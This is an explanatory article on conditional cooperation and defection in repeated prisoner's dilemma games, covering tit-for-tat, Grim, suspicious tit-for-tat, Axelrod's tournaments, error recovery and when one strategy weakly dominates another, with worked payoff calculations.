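# Conditional cooperation and conditional defection in repeated games, and when a high cost of defection makes them equilibria

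## Repeated games, payoffs and equilibrium

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and after each round they see what the other did. Game theorists use repeated games to study ongoing dealings, such as those between two shops that set their prices every week or neighbouring farmers who help with each other's harvests. Repetition matters because each player can respond to what the other did earlier. A farmer whose neighbour didn't help last autumn can refuse to help this autumn, and that prospect may be enough to make the neighbour help in the first place.

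A conditional strategy makes its moves depend on what the other player has done. Conditional cooperation means cooperating first and continuing only while the other player does. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Conditional defection means defecting first and then responding to the other player's moves. Whether either strategy is stable depends on the payoffs of a single round, the probability of another round, and the other strategies available to the players.

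### One round

In the basic game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Four letters stand for the possible payoffs to a player, and the numbers beside them are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his work on the game in the 1980s.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
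| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting yields T = 5 and cooperating yields R = 3, so the best reply is to defect. Against a defector, defecting yields P = 1 and cooperating yields S = 0, so the best reply is again to defect. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

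A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Yet both players would have earned 3 by cooperating, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In another example from the same entry, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, both get 3 by swapping and 1 by keeping their own. But a player who keeps their own cap and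 also receives the other's gets 4.

One choice weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. If S rises from 0 to 1 in the running example, defection only weakly dominates cooperation. It still earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, but both moves earn 1 against a defector. One player cooperating while the other defects is then also a Nash equilibrium, because the cooperator earns 1 either way and the defector would fall from 5 to 3 by switching.

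### Four orders of the payoffs

In a single round, best replies depend only on the order of the payoffs. Comparing T with R gives the best reply to cooperation, and comparing P with S gives the best reply to defection. Comparing R with P shows whether the players prefer mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Small changes to the payoffs in the running example produce three other well-known games.

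| Game | Order | T, R, P, S | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Defect | Defect |

Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove or Snowdrift, is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both, so each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each, one player yields and the other does not.

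In the Stag Hunt, each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Two hunters can take a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both hunters prefer mutual cooperation, but doubt about the partner may keep them from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly wider definition, in which T and P lie between R and S in either order.

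In Deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best reply is to defect whatever the other does. But players in Deadlock prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma would both be better off cooperating.

The table shows the four symmetric games with two players and two moves that involve a conflict of interest. Guyer and Rapoport catalogued the games with two players and two moves in 1966, and *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) reports that twelve of them are symmetric, of which eight involve no conflict of interest.

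Changing a single payoff can turn one of these games into another. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and varies T between 1 and 5. When T rises above 3, the best reply to a cooperator changes from cooperating to defecting, and the Stag Hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) describes such games with two numbers by rescaling the payoffs so that R becomes 1 and P becomes 0. T then becomes V = (T − P)/(R − P) and S becomes U = (S − P)/(R − P). Provided R exceeds P, defection is the best reply to cooperation when V is above 1, and the best reply to defection when U is below 0. The running example has V = 2 and U = −½, so it meets both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma by a wide margin.

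### Playing again, perhaps

Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that another follows. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of rounds is the sum

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.5 the players can expect two rounds, and with δ = 0.9 they can expect ten.

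Payoffs add up in the same way, with each round weighted by its probability of being played. A player who earns x₀ in the first round, x₁ in the second and x₂ in the third has an expected total of x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …. At δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation in every round gives each player an expected total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and mutual defection in every round gives each player 10. A player who earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that has an expected total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

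The same formula describes a game that certainly goes on forever but whose players care less about later payoffs, where δ is their discount factor. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, multiplies the sum by 1 − δ to put it on the scale of a single round, so the totals of 30, 10 and 14 become 3, 1 and 1.4. This scaling is optional because it doesn't change how strategies compare.

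When a game is repeated, theorists usually also require R to be at least (T + S)/2. This is about what each player would average if they took turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. The condition makes steady cooperation the best the pair can do by symmetric means. It holds in the running example, where R is 3 and (T + S)/2 is 2.5.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Now suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so it is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and both players defect in it whatever happened in the first nine. Both know this in round nine, so neither can gain anything in round ten by cooperating now. Cooperating would also earn a player 2 points less in round nine if the other cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 point less if the other defects (0 instead of 1). So both defect in round nine too. The same argument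 applies to round eight and to every round before it. Game theorists call this backward induction, and here it leaves each player with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have given.

The argument needs a base game with a single equilibrium. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first player yields and another in which the second does, so the players can make who yields in the last round depend on how they played earlier. In the Stag Hunt, they don't need to condition on earlier play, because cooperating in every round is already an equilibrium.

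Backward induction also makes strong assumptions about the players. Each must be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of this in turn, and so on. Each must also keep expecting rational play after seeing the opposite. After nine rounds of cooperation, none of which should have happened, a player must still be certain that the other will defect in the tenth. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a slight suspicion that the other player follows tit-for-tat can support cooperation until close to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction therefore describes actual conduct poorly, but it does establish that fully rational players with common knowledge of when the game ends cannot rely on later punishment to sustain cooperation.

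Every real relationship may have a last possible round, and any commonly known limit on the number of rounds is enough to start backward induction. Gregory Kavka made this point in 1983 with the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years, and so will not serve the same customer more than about 10¹² times. A constant δ sets no such limit, because the chance of reaching round k is δ to the power k − 1, which becomes tiny but never zero. If δ instead falls over time on a schedule that both players know, and stays low enough, the induction starts from the round at which the future is no longer worth protecting, as Becker and Cudd saw. The result therefore depends on assuming a constant δ, which is justified by the fact that people seldom know the date on which their dealings will cease to matter.

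### Strategies as rules

A history is the record of every move so far. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, give a three-round example: both players cooperate in round one, the first cooperates and the second defects in round two, and both defect in round three. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move after every possible history, such as the move in round four after this one, or the first move of the game after the empty history.

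The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of rounds. A two-round game has five points at which a player may have to move (the start, and one after each of the four possible outcomes of the first round), so it allows 2⁵ = 32 strategies even without randomising. A third round adds sixteen more points and raises the number to 2²¹, or just over two million. A game with no fixed end has infinitely many strategies.

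Best reply, dominance and Nash equilibrium are defined as in the one-shot game, but with strategies in place of moves and expected totals in place of single payoffs. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the best reply to an opponent who always cooperates is to always defect, which earns a total of 50. Two players who both always defect are in a Nash equilibrium at any δ, because a player who cooperated in some round would get 0 instead of 1 in that round without changing the opponent's later moves.

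A strategy also specifies what to do after histories that never occur, and Nash equilibrium places almost no restriction on those choices. For example, in a single round of Chicken where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, the second player's strategy could be to defect whatever happens. The first player's best reply is to cooperate, which earns 1 instead of 0. The second player then earns 5 and has no reason to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat that the second player would not want to carry out, because if the first player defected, the second would earn 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.

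Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium, which he defended in 1975, rules such cases out. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. In the Chicken example, the only subgame-perfect pair has the first player defect and the second do the opposite of whatever the first has done. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma one player always defects, and the other defects but would switch to cooperating after having cooperated twice. The second player never cooperates, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because if the second player cooperated twice by mistake, they would then keep cooperating and lose a point each round. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, constant defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, as the backward induction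 above shows.

The single-deviation principle, which Manea uses, makes it practical to check a strategy against every alternative at every point in the game, even though there are infinitely many of both. It is enough to check, after each history, whether a player could gain by departing from the strategy for one move and then returning to it. If no player can gain this way after any history, no player can gain from a longer departure either.

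### Which strategies are on the table

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, began his definition of a game with a finite set of strategies for each player. Changing that set creates a different game, with its own dominance relations and equilibria. This is easy to forget in repeated games, where the full set is so large that most studies consider only a few strategies.

The table compares three strategies at δ = 0.9. The first always cooperates and the second always defects. The third, usually called Grim, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Nash described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Each entry is the expected total payoff to the strategy on the left.

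| | Against Always cooperate | Against Always defect | Against Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Grim** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If only Always cooperate and Always defect are available, Always defect strictly dominates and is the sole equilibrium, just as in a single round. If Grim is added, Always defect is no longer dominant, because against Grim it earns 14 while cooperating earns 30. Two players using Grim are then also in equilibrium. If only Always cooperate and Grim are available, every pairing earns each player 30, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If Always defect is added to that set, two players using Always cooperate are no longer in equilibrium, because either could earn 50 instead of 30 by switching to Always defect. Adding a strategy can therefore create an equilibrium or remove one, so a claim that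 a strategy is dominant, or is the only equilibrium, has no definite meaning until the set of available strategies is stated.

Even backward induction depends on which strategies are available to the players. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) discusses players whose strategies must run on a machine with a limited number of internal states. If the game is long and the machine has few states, it may be that no available strategy can count to the last round. Backward induction then cannot start from that round, and strategies other than constant defection may be equilibria even though both players know when the game will end.

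## What conditional strategies do, round by round

Each of the best-known conditional strategies can be described in a sentence or two that give its first move and its response to what happens afterwards.

### The main strategies and where they come from

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments, which Axelrod (1984) describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. In the first, each of fourteen programs played 200-round games against the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The second drew sixty-two entries, and the entrants did not know how long each game would last. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat to both tournaments. It was the simplest program in each and won both times.

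With different random numbers, the second tournament could have had a different winner. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran it 25,000 times using the surviving code. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of these runs, and a related but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. They also found the original field of entries was especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

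Rapoport's program only repeats the other player's last move. It cooperates in round one only because the tournament software starts every game as if the other player had just cooperated. If the software assumed a defection instead, the same program would be suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. The documentation of the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies, also lists suspicious tit-for-tat as Mistrust.

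Both strategies appear in a game that models a race to develop artificial intelligence, where the moves are safe and unsafe rather than cooperate and defect. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes tit-for-tat under the name Conditionally Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also include suspicious tit-for-tat, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe.

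Grim, which never returns to cooperation after a defection, is also called grim trigger. The economist James Friedman used the idea in a 1971 paper on equilibria in repeated games, and the version in Axelrod's first tournament was called FRIEDMAN. The eight programs that were never the first to defect, which Axelrod called "nice", took the top eight places, and FRIEDMAN scored lowest among them.

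Generous tit-for-tat differs from tit-for-tat only in its response to defection. After the other player defects, a player using it cooperates with probability q and defects otherwise.

Win-stay, lose-shift also starts by cooperating, but it responds to the player's own last payoff. The player repeats the previous move after either of the two better payoffs, T or R, and switches after S or P. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) calls this strategy Pavlov and reports that it did unexpectedly well in simulated populations.

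David Gladstein wrote TESTER for Axelrod's second tournament, where it came forty-sixth. It defects in the first round to see how the other player reacts. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates once, which Axelrod describes as an apology, and plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every second round.

### Five numbers for a strategy

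Most of these strategies use only the result of the previous round. Game theorists call them memory-one strategies, and five probabilities define each one: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible results. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) labels each result by the payoff the player has just received. R means both players cooperated, S means only the other player defected, T means only the player defected, and P means both defected.

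| Strategy | First round | After R | After S | After T | After P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player gets R or T when the other player cooperates, and S or P when the other player defects. So a strategy with the same number after R as after T, and the same number after S as after P, depends only on the other player's last move. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call such strategies reactive. The three versions of tit-for-tat are reactive, while Grim and win-stay, lose-shift are not, because they also depend on the player's own last move.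 After T, for instance, a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, but a win-stay, lose-shift player defects again because defecting earned a high payoff.

TESTER doesn't fit in the table, because a player using it must remember whether the other player has ever defected. Neither does tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Longer memories allow far more strategies. Murase and Baek count 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round, 65,536 with two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with three, ignoring differences in opening moves.

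### Six rounds of play

The table below gives the first six rounds of several pairings, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| First player | Second player | First player's moves | Second player's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | C D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | C D C D C D | D C D C D C |
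| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | D D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| Grim | Suspicious tit-for-tat | C D D D D D | D C D D D D |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. Against a player who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses out only in the first round, then defects for as long as the other player does. When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, the players take turns defecting. Two suspicious tit-for-tat players never cooperate, although each would respond to cooperation with cooperation. Someone watching their game couldn't tell them apart from two players who always defect.

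These patterns arise because two players who copy each other produce two independent chains of moves. If the players are Ann and Ben, Ann's first move determines Ben's second, which determines Ann's third, and so on. Ben's first move starts the other chain, which runs through Ann's second move and Ben's third. Each chain repeats its first move. Two tit-for-tat players start both chains with cooperation, and two suspicious players start both with defection. With one player of each kind, one chain consists of cooperation and the other of defection, so each player alternates between the two for as long as the game lasts.

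With the payoffs used so far, alternating earns each player less than steady cooperation would. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, Grim defects in every round after the first instead of alternating, because suspicious tit-for-tat opens with a defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat still cooperates in round two, copying Grim's first move.

### What one mistake does

So far the players have always made the moves they intended. Now suppose that Ann and Ben use the same strategy and cooperate for two rounds, but Ben defects by mistake in round three. Ann sees the defection but cannot tell that it was a mistake.

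| Strategy of both players | Ann's moves | Ben's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C D | C C **D** C D C |
| Grim | C C C D D D | C C **D** C D D |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one possible course) | C C C D C C | C C **D** C C C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C D C C | C C **D** D C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C | C C **D** C C C |

Under tit-for-tat, the mistake turns one of the two chains from cooperation to defection. The players then alternate as tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat do, and only another mistake can change the pattern. If a second mistaken defection falls in the other chain, both players defect in every round from then on.

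A game from Axelrod's first tournament shows both stages. Johann Joss entered JOSS, a version of tit-for-tat that defected one time in ten after the other player cooperated. These defections were deliberate, but they affected a tit-for-tat opponent just as mistakes would. Both programs cooperated for five rounds and earned 15 points each. JOSS defected in round six, and the two took turns defecting through round 24. In those nineteen rounds, JOSS earned 50 points and tit-for-tat earned 45. JOSS defected unprompted again in round 25, and both programs defected for the remaining 176 rounds, earning one point each per round. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236. Steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

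A player can also cooperate by mistake. If every move by two tit-for-tat players has the same small chance of being wrong, whether the player meant to cooperate or defect, each chain of copied moves is half cooperation and half defection in the long run. All four results are then equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round. This holds however rare the mistakes are, provided the game goes on long enough, because rarer mistakes both start and end runs of defection less often.

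Under Grim, Ann defects from round four onwards. Ben cooperates in round four, because Ann has not yet defected when he chooses that move, and then defects forever as well. In the five-number version of Grim, a player also responds to their own defection, so Ben would already defect in round four. That version would also return to cooperation if both players cooperated by mistake in the same round, whereas Grim as Axelrod describes it never would.

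With generous tit-for-tat, a player responds to a defection by cooperating with probability q, and the defections end the first time either player does so. A mistake therefore leads to (1 − q)/q further defections on average, which is two if q is one third and nine if q is one tenth. In the sequence shown above, Ann responds to the mistake by defecting, and Ben then responds by cooperating.

Win-stay, lose-shift also restores cooperation, without randomising. Ben earned T in round three, so he defects again in round four, while Ann earned S and switches to defection. Both earn P, so both switch and cooperate again in round five. Under tit-for-two-tats, the single defection does not affect later play.

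Strategies that recover from mistakes are easier to exploit. A player who always defects gets T from a generous tit-for-tat player in a share q of the rounds after the first, and from a win-stay, lose-shift player in alternate rounds. Tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had submitted it. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth, partly because it never retaliates against programs like TESTER, which do not defect twice in a row.

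Murase and Baek see the central difficulty as having to forgive a mistaken defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it was. Their strategy, CAPRI, requires the player who made the mistake to help restore cooperation. After Ben defects by mistake, Ann defects once while Ben cooperates, Ben does not retaliate, and both then cooperate again. CAPRI uses a memory of three rounds. Murase and Baek show that with a memory of only two, the same willingness to restore cooperation would let an opponent exploit the player repeatedly.

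### Three meanings of conditional defection

Here, "conditional defection" means defecting first and then reciprocating, as suspicious tit-for-tat does. The phrase could also mean defecting only in reply to a defection, but that is part of conditional cooperation, and both tit-for-tat and Grim do it. Or it could mean probing, where a player defects to find out whether the other will tolerate it.

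The difference is clearest when each kind of strategy plays against an opponent who never retaliates and against one who always does. The table gives the moves of the strategy on the left.

| Strategy | Against Always cooperate | Against Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious tit-for-tat (defects first, then reciprocates) | D C C C C C | D C D C D C |
| Tit-for-tat (defects only in reply) | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
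| TESTER (probes) | D C C D C D | D C C C C C |

Suspicious tit-for-tat and TESTER both open with a defection but respond in opposite ways to the other player's reaction. If the other player keeps cooperating, suspicious tit-for-tat never defects again, whereas TESTER goes back to defecting in round four. If the other player retaliates in round two, TESTER cooperates in round three but suspicious tit-for-tat defects, so it gets stuck in alternating defections with a tit-for-tat player. A probing player such as TESTER takes advantage of opponents who do not retaliate and goes back to cooperating with those who do.

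A strategy can cooperate for many rounds before it probes. Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER, which came twenty-seventh in Axelrod's second tournament, usually cooperated for the first one or two dozen rounds if the other player did. It then tried a defection, and it defected more often if the other player kept cooperating. While its average payoff stayed at 2.25 or above, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds. JOSS defected at random after the other player cooperated, and equally often whether or not its earlier defections had been punished, so it was not probing in this sense.

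### Other behaviour that looks conditional

A player who yields cooperates precisely when the other defects, which reverses the usual response to defection. In Chicken, this is the best reply even in a single round. The simplest repeated version is anti-tit-for-tat, which plays the opposite of the other player's last move. From the second round on, a player using it cooperates with someone who always defects and defects against someone who always cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, this rewards defection, which conditional cooperation discourages. TESTER's apology resembles yielding but lasts only one round, after which TESTER meets defection with defection.

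Some strategies change their moves over time without being conditional. A player who plans to cooperate for 198 rounds and defect in the last two will do so whatever the other player does. Danny Champion's entry in the second tournament combined a fixed schedule with conditional play. As Knight and colleagues describe it, the strategy cooperated for ten rounds whatever the other player did, then played tit-for-tat for fifteen. After that, it defected only when the other player had just defected, had cooperated less than 60% of the time overall, and lost a random draw weighted by its cooperation rate.

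An observer often cannot tell from a single game which kind of rule a player is following. Suppose someone cooperates once and then defects five times against an opponent who always defects. Tit-for-tat, Grim and a fixed plan to defect from round two would all produce that record. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see the player face an opponent who sometimes cooperates.

Players can also respond to how far ahead or behind they are. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people in their race game are more inclined to play unsafe when they fall behind, and they treat their two conditional strategies as rough stand-ins for this behaviour. However, both strategies, as defined, copy the other player's last move no matter who is ahead or by how much.

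Economists also use "conditional cooperation" for a preference, not just a strategy. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr studied the preference in 2001 with a public-goods game, in which each group member decides how much money to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Because the game was played only once, giving more when others gave more could not earn any future cooperation.

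A tit-for-tat player may care only about their own total and cooperate only for the sake of later rounds. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such a player would defect against a cooperator to get 5 points rather than 3. Someone who prefers to match the other's cooperation even in a single round must value something besides the points. If they rank mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, they rank the outcomes as in a Stag Hunt, although the points still form a prisoner's dilemma. LaPorte and colleagues mention evidence that people cooperate more when a partner has cooperated before or when they expect the partner to cooperate. Either the preference or the strategy could explain such behaviour in a repeated game, but the strategy can't explain it in a game played only once, because there are no later rounds to gain from.

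## Whether conditional strategies dominate unconditional ones

A conditional strategy weakly dominates an unconditional one if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this holds for some sets of strategies and fails for others. In some sets the unconditional strategy dominates, even though a player who responds to the other's moves has options that an unconditional player lacks.

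### The sixteen pairings

The table gives the expected totals for four strategies in the running example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9. Each entry is the total for the strategy on the left.

| | Against Always cooperate | Against Always defect | Against Tit-for-tat | Against Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
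| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 32 | 10 | 26.3 | 10 |

Most entries can be calculated from the first move and the pattern that follows it. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A constant cooperator facing a suspicious tit-for-tat player also gets 0 in the first round, but the other player copies the cooperation from round two onwards, so the total is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

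When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, the players take turns defecting. The tit-for-tat player earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which adds up to

5δ + 5δ³ + 5δ⁵ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ²) = 4.5/0.19 ≈ 23.7.

The suspicious player gets the 5s one round earlier and earns 5/(1 − δ²) ≈ 26.3. Axelrod gives the same figure for a player who unconditionally alternates defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat, because the moves are identical.

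No strategy in the table weakly dominates any other. The highest number in each column marks the best reply to that column's strategy. Always defect does best against Always cooperate, and ties with suspicious tit-for-tat against Always defect. Always cooperate does best against suspicious tit-for-tat, and ties with tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat. Each unconditional strategy is a best reply in two columns, and each conditional strategy in only one.

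### Tit-for-tat compared with always cooperating

Suppose first that nobody can use suspicious tit-for-tat, which removes the last row and column. Tit-for-tat and Always cooperate then each earn 30 against two of the three remaining strategies. Against the third, a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 9 because it stops cooperating after one loss, while Always cooperate earns 0 because it never stops. Tit-for-tat therefore weakly dominates Always cooperate. The dominance cannot be strict, because the two strategies make the same moves against anyone who never defects first.

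With suspicious tit-for-tat in the set, this dominance disappears. Against a suspicious player, Always cooperate earns 27 and tit-for-tat only 23.7. Both earn 0 in the first round, when the suspicious player defects. In round two the suspicious player cooperates, copying the cooperation it saw in round one. Tit-for-tat punishes the opening defection by defecting in round two, which earns it 5, but it gets 0 in round three when the suspicious player copies that defection. The unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so both players cooperate from round two on and it earns 3 in each round. Weighted from round two, the cooperator's payoff over rounds two and three is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, compared with 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 for tit-for-tat. The same comparison repeats every two rounds because tit-for-tat keeps punishing a player who has already returned to cooperation.

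The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the same weakness in a game between two tit-for-tat players. If one defects in a single round, the other would do better as an unconditional cooperator. In the running example, cooperating throughout earns the other player 30 from the round after the defection onward, while tit-for-tat earns 26.3.

This result also depends on δ. If δ is 0.5, tit-for-tat earns about 3.3 against a suspicious player and Always cooperate earns 3, because tit-for-tat gets a payoff of 5 early and the game will probably end soon. The other comparisons between the two strategies don't change, so tit-for-tat weakly dominates Always cooperate even with all four strategies available.

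### Why mutual defection remains an equilibrium

Tit-for-tat does not dominate Always defect, although it earns 30 rather than 14 against another tit-for-tat player. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 9 and Always defect earns 10. The difference is P − S, which tit-for-tat loses by cooperating in round one. A longer game doesn't close this gap, because both strategies earn 1 per round from round two onwards.

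No strategy can earn more than 10 against a constant defector, since cooperating with one only loses points. Axelrod states the result in terms of a population, showing that if everyone always defects, a single newcomer with a different strategy cannot earn more than the others do. Because the argument requires only that S is below P, mutual defection is an equilibrium at any δ, however many conditional strategies the players could switch to.

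Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection, so it avoids the first-round loss and earns 10 against a constant defector. Constant defection earns the same against that opponent, so a player has no reason to switch, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Failing to dominate doesn't make tit-for-tat a bad choice. Against any opponent, it falls at most one point short of 10. It earns less than 1 only in the first round of a run of defections by the other player. If that run starts after round one, the other player cooperated in the round before, when tit-for-tat earned 3 or 5, which more than makes up for the shortfall.

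The possible gain is much larger. Suppose the opponent uses tit-for-tat with probability x and otherwise always defects. Tit-for-tat then has the higher expected total if

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which simplifies to 17x > 1. A chance of just over one in seventeen that the opponent uses tit-for-tat is enough. Dominance is a stricter test than this, because even a very unlikely opponent can rule it out.

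### Leaving out one strategy at a time

With all four strategies available and δ at 0.9, there is no dominance. Removing any one of them produces exactly one case of it.

| Strategies available | Weak dominance |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate, Always defect, Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat over Always cooperate |
| Always defect, Tit-for-tat, Suspicious tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat over Always defect |
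| Always cooperate, Tit-for-tat, Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate over Tit-for-tat |
| Always cooperate, Always defect, Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always defect over Suspicious tit-for-tat |

A conditional strategy dominates an unconditional one in two of these sets, and an unconditional strategy dominates a conditional one in the other two. If no player always defects, tit-for-tat stops cooperating only against suspicious players, and doing so lowers its payoff. Always-cooperate therefore weakly dominates tit-for-tat.

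Constant defection and suspicious tit-for-tat behave differently only when the other player cooperates at some point. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 50 and suspicious tit-for-tat earns 32, because suspicious tit-for-tat defects only in the first round. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 and suspicious tit-for-tat earns 26.3. Which of the two dominates therefore depends on whether the cooperators in the strategy set retaliate.

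Many studies use only Always cooperate, Always defect and tit-for-tat. García and Traulsen (2012) argue in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that this set is biased because two of its three strategies are fully cooperative. They were studying how much cooperation a simulated population shows, but the choice of strategies also affects which ones dominate, because this set leaves out the suspicious opponent against which tit-for-tat does worse than Always cooperate.

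Their own set contains all eight reactive strategies that never randomise. Four of them are the strategies in the table above. The other four are less familiar and include cooperating once and then always defecting, and defecting once and then always cooperating. At δ = 0.9, none of these other four weakly dominates any of the four in the table.

### No strategy is best against every opponent

A larger set might still contain some cleverer conditional strategy that is a best reply to everyone. A short proof rules this out.

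Suppose some strategy is a best reply to every opposing strategy. Against someone who always cooperates, it must defect in every round, including the first, because each act of cooperation gives up 2 points. Against Grim, it must cooperate in the first round, because opening with defection earns at most 14 and steady cooperation earns 30. But a player chooses the first move before seeing anything the opponent does, so the strategy must open the same way against both and cannot be a best reply to both.

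Randomising the first move doesn't produce a strategy that does best against every opponent. A player who defects in the first round with probability x falls short of the best possible total by at least 2(1 − x) against Always cooperate and by at least 16x against Grim. No value of x makes both shortfalls zero.

Axelrod proves the same result using Always defect and Grim. He contrasts the repeated prisoner's dilemma with chess, where a player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most dangerous move. A player who assumes this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma expects constant defection and always defects in return. Always defecting guarantees a total of at least 10, but it earns only 14 against Grim or tit-for-tat, while cooperating would have earned 30.

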